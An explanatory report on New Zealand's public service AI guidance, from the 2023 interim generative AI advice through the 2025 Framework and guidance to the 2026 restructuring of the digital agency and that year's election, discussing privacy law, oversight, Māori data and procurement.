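# New Zealand's Public Service AI Framework and Government Guidance on Generative AI

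## The existing law and the interim guidance of July 2023

New Zealand has no statute on artificial intelligence. The government guides its departments' use of AI through advice, which central officials write and each department applies for itself. Older laws also bind departments, whatever technology they use. Most of the advice is in three documents. The interim guidance of July 2023 covered generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or video from patterns in its training data. The Public Service AI Framework of January 2025 covers AI of every kind. Fuller guidance on generative AI replaced the interim version in February 2025.

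The public service consists of the departments and ministries at the core of central government, each run by a chief executive. The wider public sector also includes bodies such as Crown entities, which are further removed from ministers. To help departments work together on shared problems, the Public Service Commissioner appoints chief executives as "system leads" under the Public Service Act 2020. Each sets standards and coordinates practice in one field. The Public Service Commission's *System leads* lists seven fields, four of which are relevant here. The digital lead is the Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO). The head of the Department of Internal Affairs held this post in 2023, but it has since moved to the Public Service Commission. The head of Statistics New Zealand leads on data, the head of the Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) on procurement, and the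 head of the Government Communications Security Bureau, the signals intelligence agency, on information security.

The Government Chief Privacy Officer (GCPO) sat inside Internal Affairs in 2023. The Public Service Commission does not list the post among the system leads or in its *Functional leads*, which covers a second set of cross-government roles. The GCPO still has some influence over agencies. According to Digital.govt.nz's *Agency responsibility*, agencies must assess their own privacy practice every year against the GCPO's core expectations, and the GCPO reports the results to a minister. The Privacy Commissioner is a separate watchdog, independent of the government.

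### Laws that already applied

Three general statutes already applied to government agencies that wanted to use AI. The *Privacy Act 2020* (New Zealand Legislation, 2020) covers personal information that any New Zealand agency, including a business, collects or holds. Its thirteen principles restrict how agencies collect, secure, check, reuse and share this information. *Re-Engineering NZ Govt Guidance for Trustworthy AI* (Bocacao, Knott and Lensen, 2026), a white paper from Victoria University of Wellington, notes that a model's prediction about a person is itself personal information, so the rights to see and correct one's information also apply to it. The Public Records Act 2005 requires government agencies to keep full and accurate records of their affairs, and text that an AI tool generates in a government office is a public record.

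New Zealand Legislation's *Official Information Act 1982* (1982) lets people in New Zealand ask for information that the government holds, subject to listed grounds for withholding it. Section 23, which bears directly on automated decisions, gives a person about whom an agency has made a decision the right to a written statement of the findings on material facts, the information behind those findings, and the reasons. The Office of the Ombudsman's *Requests for reasons for a decision or recommendation* (2019) explains that officials must create this statement if none exists, normally within 20 working days. Where officials inferred one fact from others, they should set out the primary facts and the process of inference. The right covers decisions about the person asking, such as a declined grant or permit, but not general policy.

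Bocacao and colleagues conclude from this that an agency breaches the Act if an AI system makes the final decision about someone and the agency cannot faithfully explain it. In their view, an approximate explanation put together afterwards is not enough. That goes further than the wording of section 23, which leaves open what counts as a machine's reasons, but the Ombudsman's insistence on the process of inference makes their reading plausible. They also say that where a statute gives a power to a particular office-holder, Parliament must legislate before an automated system can exercise it.

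### The Algorithm Charter and Māori data

The Algorithm Charter of 2020 supplements the law with voluntary commitments. Agencies sign it individually and commit to explain the decisions that algorithms inform, maintain human oversight, have the algorithms peer-reviewed, engage the communities they affect and bring a Māori perspective into their design. The charter covers AI as well as simpler algorithms, and the data lead maintains it.

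Nobody enforces the Charter, and agencies have published little about their algorithms. The consultancy Taylor Fry reviewed the first year in 2021 and endorsed the Charter's intent, but found agencies' public reporting "fragmented and incomplete". In December 2025 Bocacao and colleagues searched every signatory's website and found only one agency-wide stocktake, from the Ministry of Justice. Officials issued a toolkit in December 2023 for assessing an algorithm's impact before use, but by March 2026 no agency had published a completed assessment. Some may have completed assessments without publishing them, but that would not help the public. A government can require publication, as Canada does for its federal departments' equivalent assessments.

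The Treaty of Waitangi (Te Tiriti o Waitangi), an 1840 agreement between the British Crown and Māori chiefs, is the source of the Crown's duties to Māori. Its second article guarantees Māori authority (*tino rangatiratanga*) over their treasures (*taonga*). Bocacao and colleagues accept the claim that this guarantee covers Māori data, which is data from or about Māori people, language, culture or resources. In 2018, Te Mana Raraunga, a network of Māori data specialists, published six principles based on this claim. They include control over where the data is stored, knowledge of where it came from, and a balance between individual and group rights. The government has not made the principles mandatory. Te Kāhui Raraunga, another Māori body, published a governance model for the public service in 2023 and extended it to AI in 2025.

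### Why the system leads advised against a ban

On 26 July 2023, the Public Service Commissioner, Peter Hughes, emailed chief executives across government to say that the GCDO, Paul James, would lead AI in the public service. In the email, *System leadership of artificial intelligence* (Hughes, 2023), he said he expected James to coordinate governance and standards with the other leads, build a picture of how agencies used AI, support them as they took it up, and work with suppliers on protections. Internal Affairs released the interim guidance the same day with Statistics New Zealand and the National Cyber Security Centre, according to *DIA Guidance on using Generative AI in the Public Sector*, a note by the law firm Lane Neave. Hughes did not mention the guidance, but a one-page summary of it directly follows his email in the papers that officials later released under the Official Information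 Act. Chief executives may well have received the two together, though the papers don't prove that Hughes attached the summary.

The New Zealand Public Service's *Initial advice on Generative Artificial Intelligence in the public service* (2023) is a 13-page document issued in the name of the data, digital, procurement, privacy and cyber security leads. They wrote it for their counterparts in each agency rather than for ordinary staff, and urged those counterparts to work together on drafting their agency's own AI policy.

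The July 2023 guidance was advisory. The Public Service Commission's *System leader* says that a system lead can set mandatory standards if Cabinet approves them, but in this case the leads chose only to "recommend". A chief executive who ignored their recommendations would not have broken any rule the leads had set, though they might have breached the Privacy Act.

The leads considered a temporary ban on the tools but decided against it. Suppliers were already building generative AI into the cloud, security and creative software that agencies bought, so public servants could not avoid it. The leads assumed that it would become part of office work across the country. They also saw gains for government in quicker processes, better-targeted services, stronger cyber defence and fuller evidence for policy. They therefore advised agencies to start learning cautiously on small tasks. Four of their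 six examples involve computer code, such as translating a script from one programming language to another or explaining an error message. The other two are checking job advertisements for bias and helping policy analysts with impact analysis.

Yet the leads also recommended that agencies block access to the tools through their networks "until this guidance has been applied". The two positions are consistent if the block is temporary and each agency lifts it once it has a policy and has assessed the risks. But the leads set no deadline, gave no test for whether an agency had applied the guidance, and made nobody responsible for checking. An agency could therefore keep its block for years or lift it within a week and still say it had followed the advice.

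### The grades of advice

The leads sorted their main warnings into two grades, "strongly recommend" and "recommend".

| Grade | Subject | Advice |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly recommend | Data classified SENSITIVE or above | Do not use generative AI tools for it |
| Strongly recommend | Personal information, in tools external to the agency's environment | Do not put it in |
| Recommend | Personal information, in tools inside the agency's network | Avoid, unless (a) non-personal or synthetic data cannot do the job and (b) the agency has addressed all potential harms |
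| Recommend | "Shadow IT", meaning tools that staff use without the IT department's approval | Avoid permitting it |
| Recommend | Free and paid tools | Know that both carry risk and that free ones may carry more |
| Recommend | Access through the agency's network | Block until the agency has applied the guidance |
| Recommend | Information that the agency would withhold under the Official Information Act | Avoid putting it in |
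| Recommend | Business-critical information and systems, and public-facing channels | Avoid using generative AI for them |

SENSITIVE is a security marking for information whose release could, among other things, endanger someone's safety. The leads thought a leak at that level could be "catastrophic", and they allowed no exception, even for a tool the agency ran itself. This rule is the easiest in the document to follow because the marking is on the file.

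The rule on personal information in external tools is stricter than the law alone might suggest. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Can I send information overseas?* explains that the Privacy Act's principle on overseas disclosure does not limit sending personal information to a cloud provider that stores or processes it on an organisation's behalf. The leads worried that a chatbot company might do more than that. It could see the prompts and might keep them to train its next model, and the agency would not be able to see where they went. The leads were less worried about tools inside the agency's network, and their advice on these is less strict, but the agency must still meet both conditions before it makes an exception. The New Zealand Public Service's *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, the one-page summary, omits the word "all" before "potential harms", so anyone who read only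 the summary would see a slightly looser test.

Information that an agency could withhold is much harder to police. Some grounds for withholding are conclusive, but an official must weigh others against the public interest, normally when a request arrives, long after the text was typed. The leads were asking staff to guess the result in advance. Their wording is also inconsistent, since the item opens with "avoid" and closes with "take care". The item is also hard to reconcile with the example of the policy analyst, because the Act allows agencies to withhold free and frank advice, which makes up a good deal of policy work.

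The leads' concerns about business-critical and public-facing uses were error, bias and opacity. Generative AI can give wrong or incomplete answers, and the leads noted that complex systems cause problems where people need to understand how a decision was made.

The summary page lists two strong recommendations, but the full guidance contains four. Further into the text, the leads also "strongly recommend" human oversight in checking and interpreting outputs, and working with Treaty partners wherever Māori data or Māori interests are at stake.

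### The safeguards

An agency that decided to go ahead had steps to take first, which the summary condenses into "10 do's". It should get senior approval for its decisions on generative AI, write an AI policy and share it with the GCPO. For any testing or use, including trials, it should complete a privacy impact assessment, a written check of how the system will affect people's personal information. Senior leaders should approve the assessment, and the agency should send a copy to the GCPO.

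The GCPO would use that copy to see what further support agencies needed, but the guidance gave the GCPO no power to approve or stop a project. Assessments from every agency would still have given central government an early view of what they were doing, if the GCPO had staff to read them. Scoop's *Govt Cuts Teams Digitising Public Services & Safeguarding Privacy*, a press release opposing job losses at Internal Affairs in June 2024, says eight of the 17 roles the department was removing from its digital group were privacy roles.

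Under the New Zealand Public Service guidance, people with the authority and skill must decide how the agency uses what the tool produces. They must also validate every output before relying on it, because the tools can produce false information. Staff should also check outputs for bias against women, older people, disabled people and ethnic minorities. Keeping decisions with people fits well with the right to reasons in section 23 of the Official Information Act, since an official who made the decision can at least write down why. The guidance uses the Act as a test of what to keep out of the tools, but doesn't mention the right to reasons or the Public Records Act. The Algorithm Charter appears only as a link in the further reading.

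More of the guidance concerns security. The leads advised agencies to opt out of letting suppliers train on their data where a tool offers the choice, and to review AI-written code robustly before putting it into live systems, since such code is often insecure. They noted that the audit reports agencies rely on when buying cloud services did not yet exist in any well-understood form for generative AI. They also advised testing in a sandbox, a controlled environment cut off from working systems, where staff would use lower-risk data and check, among other things, whether a model built elsewhere gave accurate and fair results for New Zealanders.

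Agencies were to discuss with Māori partners why they were considering the tool, how it might affect Māori and services to Māori, and what Māori data it would involve. They should also ask whether that data was *tapu* (carrying sensitivity and risk) or *noa* (free of tapu), and how Māori data governance might apply. The leads acknowledged that Māori representatives held varying and sometimes strong views, and that Indigenous groups feared discrimination. The guidance was less firm about sharing power. Agencies should work with their partners, but only "may wish to consider" sharing decisions with them or exploring approaches that Māori lead. An agency could therefore consult its partners, decide alone and still be following the guidance.

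### Buying AI from suppliers

The procurement advice covers AI in the services an agency buys, which blocking a chatbot on the office network doesn't address. Some suppliers were using generative AI in their work for government, or planning to, and the leads called it essential for an agency to know about that use and, ideally, control it.

The leads also warned of lock-in. AI systems are often proprietary, and vendors can be reluctant to make them work with other vendors' systems, so switching may be costly for an agency. The technology was also moving so fast that a purchase could soon be obsolete. The leads therefore advised procurement teams to work with the agency's digital, data, security and privacy staff to research a vendor's reputation, capability, prices and supply chain. They also advised teams to consider contract terms that protect the agency against privacy, security and ethical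 risks, obsolescence, lock-in and dependence on a third party's AI. They supplied no model clauses, so each agency would have to draft and negotiate its own, often with a much larger company.

### The September revision and the reception

The leads revised the text once within weeks. Digital.govt.nz's *Managing the risks of GenAI to the public service* (2023), the web version, gives 11 September 2023 as the date of its last update. The revised PDF of the New Zealand Public Service's *Initial advice on Generative Artificial Intelligence in the public service* (2023) still has "July 2023" on its cover, so it is easy to confuse with the original, from which it differs in one section.

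In July that section urged caution with "open-source AI", software whose code anyone can inspect and adapt. The heading didn't fit the risk, because ChatGPT, which the leads themselves called the best-known free tool, is not open source, while an agency could run an open-source model on its own servers and send nothing outside. In September the heading became "publicly available AI", defined as third-party tools that sit outside the agency's own environment and that nobody has necessarily assessed to government standards or bought under a government contract. The guidance now focused on who controls the tool rather than how a company licenses its software. The grades of advice stayed the same, as did some of the text under the heading, including the remark about communities of developers with differing experience. The one-page summary on the government's website also kept the open-source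 wording.

Published reactions were few and mild. Lane Neave thought the document useful to private firms as well, since it covered concerns any organisation would have. *DIA issues its guidance on how to use generative AI* (2023), by the IT professionals' body ITP, called it "fairly sensible" and observed that many public bodies already applied the same practices to any new technology. Its one real criticism was that the advice against business-critical and public-facing uses "won't age well". ITP had in mind Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant inside the office software that most of government used. Copilot would soon let public servants summarise policy documents and draft reports behind their existing security controls. The leads listed it in their appendix as not yet available in New Zealand. Once it arrived, it would run inside an agency's own environment, where the weaker warning about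 personal information, with its two conditions, applied instead of the strong one.

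## The Public Service AI Framework of January 2025

On 26 June 2024, eleven months after the interim guidance, Cabinet's economic policy committee considered a paper on how to regulate AI across the country from Judith Collins, then Minister of Science, Innovation and Technology. The committee's minute, *Approach and Work on Artificial Intelligence* (2024), records its agreement to a "proportionate and risk-based approach" that would rely on existing mechanisms. MBIE's *Approach to work on Artificial Intelligence* dates Cabinet's agreement to July, presumably because the full Cabinet confirmed it then. Cabinet also endorsed the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. The principles, which the OECD adopted in 2019, describe trustworthy AI and do not bind its members.

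Officials usually call the policy "light-touch". The term appears in the Government Chief Digital Officer's *Public Service AI Framework*, the web page that sets out the Framework, but not in the minute's clause on regulation. According to the GCDO, Cabinet agreed to consider further regulation only to unlock innovation or address acute risks, and to prefer existing mechanisms to a standalone AI Act. "Acute" sets a high threshold, because a model could do real harm without ever causing an emergency, for example by wrongly turning down a small share of grant applications for years. In 2025 ministers restated the policy as "light touch, principles-based" in the minute released as MBIE's *Going for growth enabling AI uptake across the economy*.

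### The plan and its scope

Paul James, the Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO), launched the Framework on 30 January 2025 (Department of Internal Affairs, *Public Service AI Framework*, 2025). It consists of a one-page plan (the GCDO's *Public Service Artificial Intelligence Framework*) and a longer web page that explains it. The vision is for agencies to adopt AI responsibly, to modernise services and improve their results for New Zealanders. The plan also lists five principles, the relevant law and six pillars for the GCDO's own work. The pillars are governance, guardrails, capability, innovation, social licence (whether the public and public servants trust the government's use of AI) and "global voice" (the country's reputation abroad as an AI partner).

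The GCDO uses the OECD's definition of AI, under which an AI system infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. A model that ranks tax returns by fraud risk is therefore in scope, even though it doesn't generate text. A formula that adds up someone's entitlement probably isn't, because it involves no inference, but the Algorithm Charter may still cover it.

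### The five principles

The framework has five principles, which closely follow the OECD's five. *Release of public sector AI framework*, a summary by the law firm Russell McVeagh, gives the number as six but lists five.

**Inclusive, sustainable development.** Agencies should use AI in ways that reduce inequality and protect the environment, with a focus on innovation, efficiency and resilience. New Zealand added that focus, along with the request that agencies address unequal access to technology. Most of this principle is too general to guide a department choosing transcription software. The point about access is more useful, because an agency can check whether people without a smartphone can still reach a service once an AI assistant handles most enquiries.

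**Human-centred values.** For as long as they use an AI system, agencies should respect the rule of law, democratic values, human rights and labour rights, and keep humans overseeing the system. The OECD also mentions labour rights, but the Government Chief Digital Officer is more specific, saying that public servants "have the right to be consulted" on changes to their work and working arrangements. Non-binding guidance can't create such a right, so it must come from employment law or staff agreements, though the page's list of relevant laws includes no employment statute. The right became more important in May 2026, when the government announced that it would cut 8,700 public sector jobs. RNZ's *How to cut public sector jobs?* (2026), drawing on 16 official documents, reports that officials wanted much heavier use of AI to make the cuts possible.

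**Transparency and explainability.** Agencies should publicly disclose when they use AI systems, how the systems were developed and how they affect outcomes. They should also enable people to understand how an AI system reached an outcome that affects them. Public disclosure goes further than the OECD's text, which is mainly about informing people who deal with a system, and further than section 23 of the Official Information Act, under which an agency gives reasons only when someone asks. But agencies need disclose only what they judge "relevant and appropriate" to the use, and the GCDO prescribes no format or place for publishing it. The Framework also omits the OECD's provision that people harmed by a system should have enough information to challenge the result.

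**Safety and security.** Agencies should treat security as a core business requirement from the design stage, an approach the GCDO takes from the National Cyber Security Centre. They should keep data traceable, manage risk robustly, and involve their commercial and security staff when they buy and check AI tools. The OECD's heading for this principle begins with "robustness", which includes whether a system works properly. New Zealand's heading drops the word, and none of the five principles covers testing whether a system's outputs are accurate. The GCDO mentions inaccuracy only when explaining why the public service needs a framework. The interim guidance of 2023 was stronger on this point because it told staff to validate every output.

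**Accountability.** People with the necessary authority and skill should oversee AI at every stage. Agencies should apply the relevant governance rules, along with "reporting, auditing and/or independent reviews", and keep their expertise up to date as the technology changes. The requirement to keep up is a sensible local addition. The "and/or" is weaker, because an agency could comply by reporting to its own managers without ever commissioning an outside review. The principle also doesn't specify which official should answer for a system that goes wrong.

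None of the five principles mentions Māori. The Treaty of Waitangi appears in the section on policy context, where the one-page plan refers to the public service's commitments and to "Māori views of AI for ethics, bias and data". The interim guidance had at least included questions for agencies to discuss with their Māori partners.

### Legal force and the criticism at launch

The Government Chief Digital Officer states that the Framework is "not binding" and that agencies "are encouraged to align" with it, and recommends using it when designing AI projects, writing internal policies, planning training and evaluating systems. The Framework contains no test of compliance and no duty to report. RNZ (2025) reported at the launch that agencies "must" disclose how AI affects outcomes, but the word in the text is "should".

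Critics thought the Framework was thin. ITP's *Govt’s plan on a page for public sector AI* described it as a single PowerPoint slide with a "dearth of supporting information". It quoted Frith Tweedie of the consultancy Simply Privacy, who welcomed the Framework's arrival but found it "sorely lacking in much-needed detail". Tweedie asked what adopting AI "responsibly" meant. She also pointed out that some people in the field use "safe" to mean preventing catastrophes and others use it to mean preventing discrimination. She thought omitting AI literacy was an important oversight.

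The complaint about the slide is overstated. RNZ and ITP both quoted the longer web page at the time, so agencies had more than a slide to work from. Tweedie's point about literacy is only partly fair, because building capability is one of the six pillars, though the plan doesn't specify what staff need to learn. Her main objection holds, because the web page doesn't define "responsibly" or "safe", and an agency could not have learned from either document whether a particular chatbot was acceptable.

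The Framework's defenders have two replies. The first is that the binding rules are in the Privacy Act and other general laws. This is true, but the GCDO lists those laws without explaining what any of them requires of someone using AI, which is the help an agency would want from central guidance. The second is that the Framework was only the top layer, which is an adequate defence only if the tools beneath it were delivered. FBTech's *Public Service Safely Adopting AI* (2025) quotes the minister describing a "suite of tools", with the Framework sitting above the more detailed guidance.

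### The promised tools

The Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO) published the first of these, the new generative AI guidance, within days. The GCDO then published a two-year plan, *Artificial Intelligence in the New Zealand Public Service Work Programme to 2027*, and a set of shared resources, the *Public Service AI Toolkit*.

| Tool | Purpose | What had appeared by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI guidance | Replace the 2023 interim guidance | Published in February 2025 |
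| AI toolkit | Give agencies standard resources | Online, with a template for an agency's AI policy and advice on keeping records of AI use |
| Assurance model | Help agencies document design, risk management and ethical governance, and check AI in use | In the work programme, but not among the toolkit's listed resources |
| Safety and security certification | Standardise the checks on AI systems | In the work programme, but not among the toolkit's listed resources |
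| Expert advisory panel | Offer outside advice on AI | Not in the work programme |

The Government Chief Digital Officer (GCDO) has therefore delivered tools that help agencies write their own rules, but not tools for checking a working system against a common standard. Of the missing tools, the assurance model matters most, because it could turn the accountability principle into documents an auditor could read. The GCDO's *About the AI Toolkit* says the toolkit "will grow over time", so the GCDO may still add the model.

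The Government Chief Digital Officer counts 15 initiatives in the work programme, and only two, the assurance model and the certification scheme, come under "safe and responsible AI". The other 13 include a hub where agencies share AI resources, a laboratory for spreading successful uses, a sandbox, training, and new AI categories on the government's online marketplace for suppliers. The stated goal is to accelerate uptake. None of the 15 involves asking the public or public servants which uses of AI they would accept, although social licence is one of the Framework's six pillars.

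The Framework was supposed to sit within a national AI strategy, but the strategy did not exist until July 2025, six months after the Framework's launch. The Government Chief Digital Officer then updated the *Public Service AI Framework* to refer to the strategy, but kept the statement that the Framework is not binding. The strategy deals mainly with the adoption and commercial use of AI in the wider economy. It sets no timelines or measurable outcomes for AI in government, according to *Delivering Digital Government* (Littlewood, Gray and Crockett, 2026), a review that the Public Service Commissioner ordered.

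### The Government Digital Delivery Agency

The review followed a change in who runs the Framework. On 1 April 2026 the GCDO's functions moved from Internal Affairs to a new Government Digital Delivery Agency (GDDA) inside the Public Service Commission. *New Government Digital Delivery Agency to cut NZD spending* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the GDDA's chief executive is also the GCDO. Ministers mainly wanted to save money. Collins expected the public sector to spend $13 billion on technology over five years and thought central buying could cut this by up to 30 per cent. The Public Service Commission's *Briefings to the Incoming Minister for Public Service and Digitising Government* (2026) also described the uptake of new technology as slow and uncoordinated, "with AI as a major case in point".

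The move could have given the Framework more weight, because the Commission also manages the performance of departmental chief executives. But Littlewood and his co-reviewers concluded that the GDDA had only "paper mandates", with very limited influence over funding, design and procurement, although it cost $42 million a year and had the equivalent of 170 full-time staff. They had spent three weeks interviewing agencies, suppliers and overseas counterparts, and the Commissioner, Sir Brian Roche, published their report, "Digital Reset Plan", on 2 July 2026. The Public Service Commission (2026) also included the GDDA's limited influence in its own list of key findings.

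The reviewers concluded that the government had "AI activity rather than an AI strategy". Suppliers told them that agencies were navigating AI alone and that they saw no central guidance. The Framework had been online for 17 months by then, but the reviewers don't mention it. One large agency had to use AI tools in Australian data centres because the vendor didn't think a single customer justified the investment in New Zealand. Trials of AI note-taking in hospital emergency departments went ahead "in spite of institutional settings".

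This evidence is limited because the review was quick, most of its quotations are anonymous, and suppliers stand to gain if the government buys more AI. Justin Gray, one of the three reviewers, used to run Datacom, a large technology company. But agency leaders, who had less to gain commercially, made similar complaints about the GDDA.

Littlewood and colleagues looked to Australia for a remedy. Its Digital Transformation Agency has no statutory powers either, but it takes part in spending decisions, so departments have a reason to listen. It also has an AI branch of more than 20 people and agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The reviewers wanted New Zealand to copy the method by having a committee of chief executives approve digital projects on the GDDA's advice and denying money to projects that bypassed it. The GDDA would stop running services, concentrate on strategy, standards,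 assurance and buying, and lead on AI strategy and ethics for the whole government. Although the reviewers did not propose it, the committee could also ask for evidence of the five principles before it released funds, which would let the Framework influence projects while staying non-binding in law.

Roche said in July that he would consider the findings before deciding what to do. On 11 November 2026, four days after the general election, the Commission put a restructuring proposal to the GDDA's staff. The details come from the staff's union, the Public Service Association, as reported in News Wire's *Public Service Commission plans to cut nearly a third of New Zealand* (2026). Permanent roles would fall from 158 to 113 and fixed-term roles from 14 to one. Since 24 of the 158 permanent roles were vacant, the new structure would have room for 21 fewer permanent staff than the agency employed.

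The proposal fits the review's advice to run fewer services. It would close the unit that supports the government's main website, govt.nz, and its supplier marketplace. This complicates the AI work programme, which plans to put an AI assistant into the govt.nz app and sell AI products and training through the marketplace. The union objected that the proposal did not make clear how these sites would continue.

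The Commission would also remove the Māori Digital and Crown relationships unit and spread its work across the organisation. The review had not recommended this. The change could in theory bring Māori concerns into more of the Commission's work. The Framework's principles don't mention Māori, but the work programme promises to embed Māori views in AI services, and removing the unit would take away specialists who could hold officials to that promise.

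Duane Leo, the union's national secretary, called it "highly inappropriate" for the Commission to start such a change under a caretaker government, when it advises other agencies on how to behave in that period. News Wire found no public reply from the Commission by 14 November. The outlet expected the Commission to argue that restructuring is an operational matter for a chief executive, which is the normal position. Staff had until 2 December to comment, and the Commission does not expect the final structure to be in place until mid-April 2027.

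### The 2026 election

Labour, the main opposition party, had announced a different policy in September 2026. An Office of AI in the Prime Minister's department would coordinate policy and develop standards, and a senior minister would be responsible for AI. According to RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026), the public service would get "clear expectations" on human oversight, accountability and privacy. Labour also promised to work out the full lifetime cost of AI in the public service, and to work with iwi and hapū (Māori tribes and subtribes) on how Māori data is governed. The practical difference from the Framework might have been modest, because the office would have used existing resources and "expectations" need not be binding. The larger change would have been placing AI policy close to the Prime Minister.

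Labour cannot now form a government to carry this out. In the final count on 27 November, the governing coalition of National, ACT and New Zealand First won 65 of the 130 seats, Labour and its allies won 58, and the centrist Opportunity party won seven. MacManus (2026) points out in *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?* that Labour's side would lack a majority even with Opportunity. The coalition that chose the light-touch policy needs Opportunity's support to continue. Talks between them had begun by the end of November, but Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, thought a government was unlikely before the new year. The next minister for digital government will probably inherit an unchanged Framework and a GDDA halfway through its restructuring.

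## The generative AI guidance of February 2025

The GCDO replaced the interim guidance in February 2025, days after launching the Framework. Digital.govt.nz's *Responsible AI Guidance for the Public Service* (2025) is about 40 pages long, three times the length of the 2023 text, and covers only generative AI. Five system leads had issued the earlier guidance together, but the GCDO issued the new version and thanked the other leads in the acknowledgements. The guidance is still advisory, and each agency remains responsible for how it uses the tools.

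The GCDO's guidance starts with what agencies could gain from generative AI, such as automatic meeting notes, faster replies to information requests and help with replacing old computer systems, whereas the leads had written mostly about what to keep out of it. Ministers wanted this change. Judith Collins, by then Minister for Digitising Government, told chief executives that month that she wanted the public service to "embrace the potential of AI", according to Bocacao and colleagues. In a statement that Scoop published, she said the technology could shorten waiting times and reduce costs to government.

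| Subject | July 2023 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive or classified information | Keep anything marked SENSITIVE or above out of every tool | Keep it out of public tools |
| Personal information in external or public tools | Do not put it in | Assess the risks first, or keep it out, depending on the passage |
| Personal information in the agency's own tools | Avoid, unless the agency meets two conditions | Protect it and complete a privacy impact assessment |
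| Public-facing services | Avoid using generative AI for them | Chatbots for the public are a listed opportunity |
| Access through the agency's network | Block until the agency has applied the guidance | Monitor, and block unapproved systems as needed |

Much of the relaxation depends on a distinction between public and enterprise AI. Anyone can use a public system, usually through a website, but users cannot control its setup or easily check what happens to their data. An organisation sets up and manages an enterprise system for its own staff. Either kind can run on an open or a proprietary model. Some products do not fit neatly into either category, such as an assistant that an agency rents from an overseas supplier. It is an enterprise tool in practice, but the agency controls much less of it than it would of a model on its own servers.

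### The responsible official and risk assessment

The GCDO recommends that each agency put one senior official in charge of adopting generative AI, perhaps the chief digital, risk or data officer. This person should:

- keep the agency's work in line with the Framework
- coordinate the teams that use generative AI
- manage risk and assurance
- set the agency's rules on use
- take part in cross-government AI forums and keep up with changing requirements
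- act as the agency's contact with the GCDO, for example on buying secure and well-supported tools
- involve iwi Māori.

The interim guidance had asked for senior approval without saying who should give it, so staff now have a clearer idea of whom to ask. The drawback is that the same person promotes the technology and judges its risks. A chief digital officer who has committed budget to a new assistant may judge its risks leniently. A chief risk officer would probably be stricter, but the GCDO expresses no preference between the two.

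The assurance regime was still in development, so the GCDO encouraged agencies to do their own risk assessments and give higher-risk uses more oversight. For significant work, the GCDO also points them to the Algorithm Charter's impact assessment toolkit. Digital.govt.nz doesn't define "high risk", but gives an example in which a privacy breach is likely and would be serious. In the example, an official asks staff for a privacy impact assessment, mitigations and an internal test, then lets the project proceed. This approach is less helpful for a tool that summarises complaints slightly worse when the writer's English is poor than for a possible leak, because no single error looks severe. Of the ten scenarios in the guidance, only one, on Māori data, raises the possibility of not using the system.

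### Privacy and security checks

Agencies should certify and accredit every generative AI system before staff can use it. Certification checks that the security controls are in place, including monitoring that can detect misuse. Accreditation is the formal decision to accept the remaining risk and let the system run. This advice is more authoritative than most of the document because it comes from the New Zealand Information Security Manual, which sets out controls for security requirements that Cabinet has made mandatory.

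Agencies should also label sensitive documents and limit who can open them. An enterprise assistant may be able to search an agency's files, so a badly filed personnel report could appear in an answer. In the GCDO's example, testers discover that a new public chatbot can retrieve privileged information, and the labels help the agency fix the fault before launch.

The advice on privacy impact assessments is inconsistent. The governance section calls for one where a system uses personal information, while the privacy section calls for one before any testing or use. The broader wording is safer because staff may type personal details into a tool that was not meant to handle them. The GCDO also dropped the 2023 request that agencies send a copy of each assessment to the Government Chief Privacy Officer. This reduces agencies' paperwork, but central government has lost an early source of information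 about their projects.

### Human review and the public register

The guidance on Digital.govt.nz tells staff never to treat generated text as authoritative. They should check that cited sources are legitimate, compare the answer with trusted information, consult experts or affected communities, and tell their manager that they used the tool. People should be involved wherever AI supports a decision, and managers must be able to explain how and why they used it. Agencies should also test public tools with disabled people and check outputs for bias against Māori, Pacific and other communities.

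The GCDO also fills a gap in the Framework by advising that an agency's policy should explain how members of the public can challenge an outcome that involved generative AI. The GCDO doesn't set out a procedure, so the value of this advice depends on what each agency writes.

In 2023 the leads used "strongly recommend" for protecting data, human oversight and working with Treaty partners. In the February 2025 guidance, the GCDO uses the phrase only for agencies publishing how they use AI, ideally in an up-to-date register. A register entry might give the type of AI, the project's stage, the problem it addresses, and who uses it and how. Agencies may leave out classified uses.

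That describes a list of systems, but in two of the scenarios an employee records the use of AI for a single report. In a department where hundreds of people use an assistant every day, a register of individual uses would soon be too long to read. A list of systems is more practical, and the public would learn more from it.

### Māori data and overseas jurisdiction

The GCDO kept the 2023 questions about a tool's purpose, its effects on Māori and whether the data is *tapu* or *noa*, but weakened the advice on partnership. Agencies should follow "existing Māori-Crown relationship approaches" and explore shared decision-making "where sensible". Bocacao and colleagues point out that the guidance never mentions the Treaty of Waitangi. They think MBIE's guidance for businesses, published in July 2025, does more to affirm Māori sovereignty over data, although only the Crown has formal commitments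 to iwi.

Under the guidance, staff should read a public AI system's terms on privacy and model training before entering Māori data. They should ask the responsible official about any concerns and consider another tool if still unsure. The GCDO also warns that models built overseas may not reflect Māori experience, and suggests identifying bias by involving iwi in developing and managing systems.

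Data may come under the laws of any country where a supplier stores, processes or sends it, so agencies should ask suppliers where they handle data and understand the laws there. Agencies do not have to keep data in New Zealand. When the best tool runs only overseas, they face a difficult choice, because a contract with the supplier can't override a foreign court order. The choice is harder for Māori data because Te Mana Raraunga's principles favour local storage as a way to keep control.

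### Buying generative AI

An agency should first ask whether AI is the best solution. It should work out what it needs, what the AI would do and how the product would fit its existing systems. Ministers and suppliers are both pressing for adoption, so a procurement team may find it useful to have this question in official guidance.

The team should then write evaluation criteria that state any preconditions, cover privacy and security, and include an exit strategy. A good exit strategy would explain how the agency would get its data back in a usable form and how staff would work during a change of supplier, though the GCDO leaves these details to the agency. Digital.govt.nz also warns that a product may be free at first and expensive later, so an agency can learn little from a free trial with 20 staff about the price for 5,000.

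The guidance recommends that contracts require suppliers to give advance notice of material changes, so that the agency can test a new version before staff receive it. Without such a clause, a supplier could replace the model behind an approved assistant and leave the agency relying on an out-of-date risk assessment. The advice appears only in the security section, where a procurement officer might miss it, and it doesn't define "material" or suggest a notice period.

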